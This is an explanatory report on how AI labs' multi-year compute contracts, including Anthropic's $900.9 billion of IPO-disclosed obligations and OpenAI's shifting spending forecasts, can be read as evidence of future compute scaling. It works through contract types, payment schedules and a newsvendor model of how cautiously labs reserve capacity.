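# AI labs' multi-year compute contracts as evidence of future scaling

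## What a compute commitment is and what it could tell a forecaster

A compute commitment is an AI company's promise to buy or lease computing power in the future. Compute means the processing capacity of specialized chips in data centers, or the use of that capacity. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need it to develop new models and run existing ones for customers. Two of them have promised to spend far more than their present income. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke in late 2025 of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $900.9 billion of obligations running to 2045, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

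Labs sign compute contracts before they know whether they will have the money to pay for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risk in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a lab that expected this growth would order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. Amodei said that if revenue came to $800 billion instead, nothing could save the lab from bankruptcy. But a lab that orders too little compute loses the customers it can't serve to competitors. EconoTimes reports that Amodei handles this by planning around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one that Anthropic expects to beat about nine times in ten.

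Forecasters use the same contracts to predict future compute. If a company with inside knowledge stakes its survival on having a certain amount of compute in 2029, that looks like evidence about 2029. In September 2026, investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) pieced together Anthropic's deals for chips and power and projected that its compute would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. They took demand as given, although the lab was guessing at demand when it signed.

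A contract's usefulness as evidence also depends on which of the lab's beliefs it reflects. Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy far more compute if it expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. It might take one year, two, or conceivably five. On that account, the size of a commitment reflects a cautious estimate of future sales and is a poor guide to how capable the lab expects its models to be.

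### Who signs, and why so early

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. They rent from cloud companies. The largest of these, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, while CoreWeave is a smaller company that specializes in AI. The cloud company relies on a chip supplier, such as Nvidia or Broadcom, and on a developer who provides the site, power connection and permits and constructs the building. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds lend most of the money.

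One company can have several of these roles. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, compete with it and buy its products. Anthropic has warned investors that such suppliers could put their own computing needs first.

Amodei estimates that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, but some waits are longer. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists signed leases that begin as late as 2029. The company orders components according to its suppliers' lead times, and it expects to sign long-term power contracts for new sites before those sites have customers. Each company in the supply chain commits early and wants a commitment from the next one to cover its own.

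### The units

Engineers measure data centers in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. For a lab that rents, Amodei's rough figure is $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. Forecasters can use this figure to convert a dollar commitment into capacity. For example, $100 billion spread over ten years pays for at most about one gigawatt.

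Power is only a proxy for computing speed, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by expressing a stock of mixed chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 0.6 GW and 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100e a year later. Power roughly tripled while computing capacity more than quadrupled, so a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth in computing capacity.

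Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, often by multiplying the latest month by twelve (*The State of AI*). When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is much higher than the revenue it has actually received. Anthropic's run-rate passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), but its actual revenue for the first half of that year was $16.28 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

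On the supplier's side, a commitment appears as remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet earned. CoreWeave's RPO is the contract price minus what it expects to lose to service credits and late delivery, and minus committed capacity that it has the right to resell. The figure therefore already includes CoreWeave's own estimate of delays. CoreWeave's RPO was $98.8 billion in March 2026, and the company expected to earn 36% of that within two years and the rest over the following five. Some suppliers also publish a larger figure called "revenue backlog". CoreWeave defines this as RPO plus other amounts it estimates it will earn from committed customers if it delivers.

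### Kinds of promise

People use "commitment" for anything from a remark on a podcast to rent due within days. The table lists the kinds of commitment from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of promise | What the lab has agreed to | If the lab changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Public target | Nothing; an executive has named a figure | It owes nothing |
| Letter of intent | To negotiate a contract along certain lines | It usually owes nothing |
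| "Up to" agreement | A minimum, which may be zero, with room for more | It owes the minimum |
| Cancelable contract | A price and a term, with a right to leave early | It owes the notice period and any exit fee |
| Take-or-pay contract | A minimum payment, whether or not it uses the capacity | It owes the minimum, as the supplier delivers |
| Lease not yet commenced | To rent particular buildings or machines once they are ready | It owes the rent from the day of handover |
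| Lease in force | To pay rent on capacity that it already holds | It owes the remaining rent |

The order is rough, since a badly drafted lease can be easier to escape than a good take-or-pay contract. The last three kinds differ less in legal force than in how much still has to happen before the lab pays. Anthropic, for example, owes its take-or-pay minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

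At the weak end, OpenAI announced partnerships in 2025 with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD that added up to more than 30 GW, though The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* adds that much about those deals remains unclear. In the middle, notice periods matter a great deal. According to a passage in SpaceX's share-sale filing highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, and either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The payments would total roughly $44 billion over the full term, but at any given moment either side could count on only three months, or $3.75 billion.

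Leases that have not started are easy to overlook because tenants list them in the notes to their accounts, not on the balance sheet. In March 2026 CoreWeave, which is a tenant as well as a supplier, owed about $17 billion in future payments on operating leases in force and $40.7 billion on leases that had not started. The $40.7 billion excluded one 525-megawatt site with rent of around $19 billion, because the exact amount depended on construction costs.

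Honest figures for the same deal can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A lab signs five-year leases with a cloud company for three buildings. The rent over the full term is $10 billion for building A, $20 billion for B and $20 billion for C. The lab must pay for A and B whether or not it uses them, while C is an option. So far the developer has borrowed money only for A. The press release gives the total as $50 billion, the lab's accounts show $30 billion, and an analyst who counts only financed capacity gets $10 billion. Spread over five years at $10 billion per gigawatt-year, these totals correspond to 1 GW, 0.6 GW and 0.2 GW. A reporter who divides the $50 billion by five also gets $10 billion, but that is the yearly rent for all three buildings, whereas the analyst's figure is five years' rent for A.

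### From a signature to a better model

A signed compute contract leads to a more capable model only if someone finances, builds and powers the capacity, the lab pays for it and uses it, some of that use goes to research, and the research works.

A compute contract can help finance the hardware it covers. Epoch AI traced one such deal, for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the machines are the collateral. Investors committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The $4.5 billion without that protection pays 8.5% interest, against 5.75% for the largest protected portion. Epoch AI concludes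 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for a lab whose deal is backed by a rich supplier. The evidence is weaker for a lab relying on its own credit, since only about an eighth of the money came without Broadcom's support.

Construction and power take longer to arrange than money. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) puts the company's contracted power at about 3.7 GW in mid-2026, of which 1.5 GW was active. Most of that gap is the normal lag of a growing business, but some of it can turn into delay. CoreWeave lists grid shortages, late components, developers who cannot raise funds and local opposition among its risks, and in November 2025 it announced that an outside developer was running late on several data centers. Such a delay hardly shows in the dollar totals, because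 the lab gets its compute later and pays later, and the commitment stays the same size.

The lab then has to pay. Kahn writes that Anthropic owes much of its computing bill regardless of use, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." A lab whose revenue falls short can raise more capital, renegotiate, pass capacity on to someone else or default. In most of those cases somebody still runs the chips, so a forecast of the world's compute can be accurate even if the forecast for that lab is badly wrong.

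A lab can use the capacity for inference or R&D. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to serve users. R&D includes experiments, data generation and training, including training runs for models the lab never releases. The final training run, which produces the released version, is only one part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024.

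The lab does not fully control that division, because it depends partly on demand. In Amodei's simplified model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half goes to inference and brings in $150 billion of revenue, the other half goes to training, and the lab makes $50 billion. If each dollar of inference still brought in three dollars of revenue but customers wanted only $30 billion of inference, revenue would be $90 billion. The lab would lose $10 billion, and its researchers would have $70 billion of compute. If customers wanted $70 billion of inference, the lab would make $110 billion and research would get $30 billion. So under the same commitment, weaker sales leave more compute for research, as long as the lab can keep paying.

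Research compute has diminishing returns. Amodei describes them as logarithmic, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor yields about the same improvement each time. Raising research compute from 50% to 70% of the budget multiplies it by only 1.4, and he thinks the extra money might do more good in inference or in hiring engineers.

These risks are correlated. If models improve less than customers hoped, the lab earns less revenue, lenders who relied on that revenue grow cautious, and developers find it harder to fund buildings that the lab has already leased. Multiplying a separate probability for each step would therefore underestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

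### Three tests of a reliable signal

A commitment could be a good signal in three respects: whether the promised amount arrives, whether it arrives on time, and whether knowing about it makes a forecast more accurate than extending the past trend would.

The usefulness of a compute commitment to a forecaster doesn't depend only on whether the lab keeps it. If a lab always received 60% of the compute it announced, two years late, a forecaster who knew the pattern could still use its announcements to make very good predictions. A commitment that is kept exactly can also tell forecasters nothing new. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But its capacity in gigawatts had already tripled in each of the two previous years, and extrapolating that trend would have predicted about the same growth, so the commitment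 adds some confidence to the forecast and very little else.

For larger totals, the comparison depends on delivery dates. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 kept tripling every year, it would pass 30 GW around the middle of 2028. Partnerships that deliver 30 GW before then imply faster growth than the trend, while delivery in 2031 implies a marked slowdown. A 30 GW total without a schedule should not move a forecast in either direction.

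22V Research's tally of Anthropic's deals shows a fifteenfold increase in gigawatts over four years, or about a doubling each year. Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on compute, in dollars, has been growing fourfold a year. The difference in units is not enough to explain that gap. Either Anthropic expects to slow down sharply or, more plausibly, it has not yet signed for much of the compute it will want in 2029. If the latter is true, the contracts for distant years are a lower bound, and a forecaster who used them as the central estimate would guess too low.

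## Anthropic's filings: $900.9 billion of commitments running to 2045

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures are more trustworthy than an executive's remarks on a podcast. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), appeared on October 26. It contained accounts up to June 30 but left the total of the company's spending commitments blank. On November 2 Anthropic filed an amendment that added third-quarter results and put the total at $895.4 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, gave a total of $900.9 billion and a price range of $70 to $78 per share.

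Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83, and they began trading on November 19, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Two days before trading began, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The $900.9 billion is therefore the total as of November 10 rather than a final one. It had already risen by $5.5 billion in the eight days between the first two amendments.

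### Why the totals differ

Between late September and mid-November, the press published at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic signed new contracts during those weeks, but much of the spread comes from counting different things.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists the main components. On June 30 Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a minimum amount, over terms of one to 20 years. It also had about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and were due to begin between 2026 and 2028. Agreements it signed or amended after June 30 added about $245 billion. These add up to $832 billion, but the filing's categories overlap, so the real total in October was probably lower. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*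 (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic also expects to buy $125–150 billion of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, between 2028 and 2031, but it left that estimate out of its table of obligations.

Reuters reported the earliest of the six totals after its reporters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. KSL carries the story as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the November 2 amendment.

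| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn, October 26 | Minimum purchases of cloud computing, without chip leases |
| $518 billion | Reuters in KSL, September 29 | The least Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of agreements plus the $125–150 billion TPU estimate |
| $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | The $475 billion plus chip leases, at their highest value |
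| $895.4 billion | Rijo, November 3 | All purchase commitments and leases signed by November 2, without the TPU estimate |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, November 14 | The comparable total on November 10 |

Even the smallest total includes some weak commitments. Of Kahn's $475 billion, $389.9 billion is for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to $269.4 billion at the time, which leaves $120.5 billion, exactly the maximum value Forlini gives for the SpaceX deals through 2029. So about a quarter of the $475 billion depends on an arrangement that either side could end on 90 days' notice, under the terms SpaceX disclosed earlier.

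Forlini's total combines an estimate with $417 billion of signed contracts. Forlini writes that Anthropic agreed to these contracts on December 31, 2025, but that date looks wrong. On that day, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, or about $105 billion in total. Most of the $417 billion must date from 2026.

The best figure for Anthropic's signed commitments is $900.9 billion. Adding the TPU estimate would bring the total to between $1.03 and $1.05 trillion.

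### The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The November 2 amendment gives minimum payments for the three big cloud companies, which Sean summarizes.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
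| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These total $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion. Sean calculates that if Anthropic spreads its payments evenly over each contract, the three clouds will receive about $34 billion a year. At Amodei's rough price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that pays for 2.3 to 3.4 GW.

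A true-up is the payment that covers a shortfall. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion and get nothing for it. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to use the capacity, since extra computing below the minimum adds nothing to its total bill. It would leave chips idle only if it had no customers to serve and no experiments to run. This makes a take-or-pay minimum good evidence that the chips will be used, as long as the cloud company installs them.

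Anthropic's right to drop undelivered blocks makes the Microsoft contract weaker evidence. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. While compute is scarce, Anthropic would probably wait for a late block. If demand had weakened and prices had fallen, it could cancel the block and either buy the same capacity for less elsewhere or go without it. So the commitment is most likely to shrink when demand weakens, which is when a forecaster would most want to rely on it.

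### Buildings first, chips later

More than two-thirds of the total lies outside those three minimums, much of it in leases. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Under a newer program, Anthropic Direct, partners find the site and power, then build and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the chips without going through a cloud company. Forlini puts the program's rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The first site opened in 2026.

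Anthropic says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Accelerators, or AI chips, account for most of the cost of an AI data center, so a lease on a building without them commits Anthropic to only a small part of the eventual cost. Such a lease is good evidence of where chips could go but weak evidence of how many Anthropic will install. To fill the buildings, Anthropic would have to commit far more money than it has so far.

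When a lease has not commenced, the start of rent also depends on developers and chip suppliers. Deliveries under one large lease backed by Broadcom start only in 2027, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

The longest obligations are for power. Global Data Center Hub reports that some power and data center contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with take-or-pay payments and prices that rise every year. Some sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity, and Anthropic has to pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. A rise in gas prices would increase its spending without adding any compute. The Broadcom equipment leases last five years. A 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips, most of which Anthropic has yet to order.

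### The payment schedule

According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, including that $70.7 billion, before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion, about half the total, falls between 2031 and 2045 and averages only about $30 billion a year.

That second half is a poor guide to compute. If Anthropic pays the three cloud minimums at an even pace, they account for about $118 billion of it. The other $331 billion must come from leases, smaller suppliers and long power contracts, so a good part of that money probably pays for buildings and electricity.

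Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its IPO, which is enough to cover the first year of its commitments. A forecast of its compute for those 12 months is more at risk from late delivery than from a missed payment.

Anthropic's past spending provides a baseline for the growth its schedule implies. The company spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year.

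If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, or about 1.41-fold a quarter, its next four quarters would cost roughly $13.9 billion, $19.7 billion, $27.9 billion and $39.4 billion, or $101 billion in all. Its contracts for the same 12 months come to $70.7 billion, about 70% of that. Even without further spending, these contracts imply growth of about 2.4-fold a year. Growth would be slower only if Anthropic received capacity late, renegotiated or defaulted.

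This comparison is approximate, and neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI published it. The schedule shows when obligations fall due, while the third-quarter figure is an expense, which a company records as it uses the compute. If Anthropic paid a deposit in 2027 on capacity that arrives in 2028, the deposit would count toward the $70.7 billion but not toward 2027 expenses. Lease payments can also include interest, and a small part of the commitments is not for computing. The trend is also uneven. Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% between the second and third quarters, compared with the 41% that steady fourfold yearly growth would have produced.

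After September 2027, contracted spending falls far below the trend. Anthropic's contracts commit it to $380.9 billion from October 2027 through the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. If spending kept growing fourfold each year, the first 12 months of that period would cost about $404 billion, more than the contracted total for the whole period.

The gap probably reflects contracts that Anthropic has not yet signed. Global Data Center Hub notes that the company buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so by November 2026 it would probably have signed for most of what it wants until early 2028 and for much less after that, whatever its plans for 2029. Its purchase commitments also nearly quintupled in the first half of 2026, so a schedule drawn up at the start of the year would have been badly out of date by summer.

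The contracts for those years also fall well short of 22V Research's projection of more than 30 GW. At Amodei's price, $117 billion a year pays for 8 to 12 GW. Payments will probably rise over the period, but even $150 billion in 2030 would pay for at most 15 GW. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that 22V Research counted power and sites for which Anthropic has not yet bought chips.

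The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth rates matters for forecasting who will have the most compute. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion that Epoch AI reports for 2026, and both companies' spending keeps growing at past rates, Anthropic will overtake OpenAI in spending in the second half of 2027. Small changes in either rate would move that date by a year or more.

### What a commitment reveals about the buyer's own forecast

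Anthropic considered its own forecast of demand when deciding how much compute to contract for, so it should be possible to infer the forecast from the contracts. Economists study this kind of choice as the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose a lab decides today how much compute, Q, to reserve for a future year. Under a long-term contract each unit costs c, whether or not the lab uses it. Demand, D, is uncertain. If it turns out to be higher than Q, the lab buys the difference at short notice for a higher price, s. Its expected cost is

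cQ + s × E[max(D − Q, 0)]

where E means the average over all the levels of demand that the lab thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Reserving one more unit costs c for certain. It saves s, but only if demand exceeds Q. The lab should therefore keep adding units as long as s × P(D > Q) is greater than c, and stop when

P(D > Q) = c/s

If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, s = 1.5c and c/s is two-thirds. The lab therefore reserves an amount that demand has a two-in-three chance of exceeding, which is the 33rd percentile of its forecast. It accepts that it will probably run short because an idle unit wastes the full price c, while buying a missing unit short-term costs only 0.5c more than reserving it would have.

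For example, suppose a lab thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 9 GW. A gigawatt for a year costs $10 billion under a long-term contract and $15 billion under a short-term one.

| Amount reserved | Percentile of demand | Expected cost | Cost of idle capacity if demand is only 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 GW | 10th | $72.45 billion | $6 billion |
| 5 GW | 33rd | $70 billion | $20 billion |
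| 6 GW | 50th | $71.25 billion | $30 billion |

The lab minimizes its expected cost by reserving 5 GW. A forecaster who took 5 GW as the lab's central estimate would put that estimate 1 GW too low.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around roughly the 10th percentile. In this model, that would minimize cost only if c/s were 0.9, meaning short-term compute cost just 11% more. But Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more". So price alone probably doesn't explain such a cautious rule.

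Fear of insolvency can explain it. A lab that reserves too much loses money on idle capacity and may also go bankrupt. If each extra unit reserved adds k to the expected loss from insolvency, the lab should stop at P(D > Q) = (c + k)/s. With s = 1.5c, a lab that stops at the 10th percentile is acting as if k were 0.35c, or an extra 35 cents of expected loss for every dollar committed. In the example, moving from the 33rd percentile to the 10th raises the expected cost by only 3.5% but cuts the most the lab can waste on idle capacity from $20 billion to $6 billion, which is a good trade for a company that might not survive a bad year.

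The chance that short-term compute will not be available at any price is a reason to reserve more. A lab that can't buy more compute loses sales, so s becomes the revenue lost per unit. Anthropic's revenue was $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter, according to Dina. If that ratio also held for the last unit, c/s would be about 0.58 and the lab would reserve up to the 42nd percentile, or higher if customers who leave don't come back.

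Amodei also didn't make entirely clear what the 10th percentile refers to. He was describing growth in the business, and a lab with large cash reserves could survive a 10th-percentile year for revenue even with more compute than it needed that year. He made the remark before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts.

The schedule allows a rough check, assuming that Anthropic's median forecast is the fourfold trend, with its $101 billion over the next 12 months, and that the uncertainty is symmetric in percentage terms. If the $70.7 billion of contracts is the 10th percentile, the 90th percentile is about $144 billion, a believable range for one year at a company growing this fast. If the $70.7 billion is the 33rd percentile, the 10th percentile is about $35 billion, which is less than Anthropic already spends, and the 90th is about $290 billion. The 10th percentile therefore fits better,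 although nobody outside the company knows its median forecast.

### Short-term compute in the third quarter

Reserving too little compute can be expensive for a lab. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In an explanation quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss to the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic did not disclose how much more it paid for short-term compute than it would have paid under long-term contracts. If the markup was 50%, the same compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, and the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

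The purchases are strong evidence that Anthropic needed more compute than it had contracted for. The company also told investors that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past and that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. But we can't tell from one such quarter which percentile Anthropic aims for, because a lab that reserves at either the 10th or the 33rd percentile should expect to run short in most periods. Anthropic could also have had to buy some compute at short notice because compute it had already reserved was delivered late.

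Not all of the extra need came from customers, either. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, a slowdown that *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) treats as one of the main findings in the amended filing. Compute spending grew 77% in the third quarter. Some of the difference comes from the higher price of short-term compute, and some may come from research.

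Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its Anthropic Direct sites open, so its compute can grow faster than its spending during the switch. The $70.7 billion due over the next 12 months is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter. But if short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, the third quarter's compute would have cost only about $33 billion a year at long-term prices, and $70.7 billion would buy about 2.2 times as much at those prices.

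## OpenAI's spending plans: $1.4 trillion, $600 billion, $856 billion

OpenAI has never published a prospectus. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Outsiders therefore have to piece together its spending promises from executives' remarks, leaks to reporters and suppliers' filings. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, these sources gave totals of $1.4 trillion, then $600 billion, then $856 billion. Most of the fall to $600 billion and some of the rise to $856 billion came from counting different things, not from changes in OpenAI's plans.

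### Where the totals came from

*OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reported the projection that OpenAI gave investors in early September 2025. The $115 billion is so far below every later total that it was probably net of revenue. By October, OpenAI had deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for more than 20 GW. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* based its $1 trillion total on OpenAI executives' estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt. Altman then said that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion to develop 30 GW, according to CGTN (2026).

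In February 2026, during a funding round, OpenAI gave investors a much lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited by Ghaffary (2026) in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the projection had risen to about $750 billion, according to OODA Loop (2026). The Financial Times later saw a presentation containing the $856 billion figure, which OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026) compares this figure with the one from February in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

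| Total | Date | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Late 2025 | Eight years | The cost of developing 30 GW |
| $600 billion | February 2026 | Through 2030 | Planned spending on compute |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | Through 2030 | Projected spending on compute, after new cloud contracts |
| $856 billion | July 2026, reported in September | 2026 through 2030 | Forecast spending on compute and infrastructure |

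None of these figures is a sum of signed contracts. The first is a public target, although Altman called it a commitment. The other three are internal forecasts, which OpenAI can revise at any time.

### The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the executives' estimate of the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt. The $1.4 trillion therefore appears to be the total construction cost, which the cloud companies and developers would pay and recover from OpenAI over several years, partly after 2030. The $600 billion is what OpenAI itself expected to spend by 2030.

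A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose OpenAI starts with the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025 and pays Amodei's $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. The gigawatt-years it would rent are the average of each year's starting and ending capacity, added up over the five years from 2026 to 2030. The last path in the table uses forecasts from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, and OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, taken here as 12.

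| Path to 30 GW | Capacity at end of 2030 | Gigawatt-years, 2026–2030 | Rent, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, arriving at the end of 2033 | 11 GW | 26 | $260–390 billion |
| Steady growth, arriving at the end of 2030 | 30 GW | 52 | $520–780 billion |
| 5.5 GW in 2026, 12 GW in 2027, 30 GW in 2030 | 30 GW | 72 | $720 billion–$1.08 trillion |

OpenAI would need to spend about $600 billion to reach 30 GW by the end of 2030. It would need to spend less by then if it meant to reach 30 GW over the eight years Altman mentioned. Two months later, in April, OpenAI told investors that it would have 30 GW by 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It had kept its target in gigawatts and moved the date earlier.

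So the fall came mostly from a change of definition. OpenAI may also have trimmed its plans a little, since Amodei's prices are too rough to rule that out. But a forecaster who halved an estimate of OpenAI's future compute because of the February headlines would have made a mistake.

### The rise to $856 billion

The increase from $600 billion to $750 billion looks real. OODA Loop attributes it to new agreements with cloud companies, and Parekh gives a figure of $665 billion from earlier in the year, so the projection seems to have risen in steps. OpenAI also raised its forecast of 2030 revenue, from more than $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July.

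It is more doubtful that the remaining $106 billion reflects a change of plan. OpenAI's projection is unlikely to have risen that much within July, and Stan points out that February's figure covered only compute, while the presentation's figure covered "computing power and infrastructure". The broader category could include equipment or building work that the $750 billion left out. On this reading, about three-fifths of the rise came from a change of plan and most of the rest from a change of definition.

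The change of plan may mainly have been to build capacity sooner. Both July figures fall within the range for the third path in the table, which has the same 30 GW in 2030 as the second but much more capacity in 2027 and 2028. OpenAI could therefore have raised its planned spending by $150 billion or more without raising its 2030 target.

### The signed deals

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would cost $614 billion through 2030 if every party kept to schedule. Annual spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The $614 billion is 72% of the $856 billion forecast. For the remaining 28%, OpenAI either had undisclosed contracts or had not yet signed any.

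The cloud contracts in the table come from Moerdler's list. The dates for CoreWeave come from Tunguz, a venture capitalist who in late 2025 added up OpenAI's deals and got $1.15 trillion over 2025–2035. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s $300B bubble* covers the AMD and Broadcom agreements, and Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports one of the newest contracts. The source for the Ohio leases is *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a press release by the landlord's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis.

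| Supplier | Size | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Typically five to eight years | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | About $250 billion | Typically five to eight years | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Typically five to eight years | Cloud computing |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Cloud computing |
| TensorWave | 457 MW | Six years | Cloud computing on AMD chips |
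| SB Energy | 8 GW | 20 years | Data centers in Ohio |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | 2026–2029 | Chips |
| AMD | 6 GW | 2026–2029 | Chips |

In January 2026, OpenAI and Cerebras, which makes very large chips for fast inference, also announced 750 MW of compute to come online in stages through 2028. Nvidia's part in the 2025 totals was based on a letter of intent.

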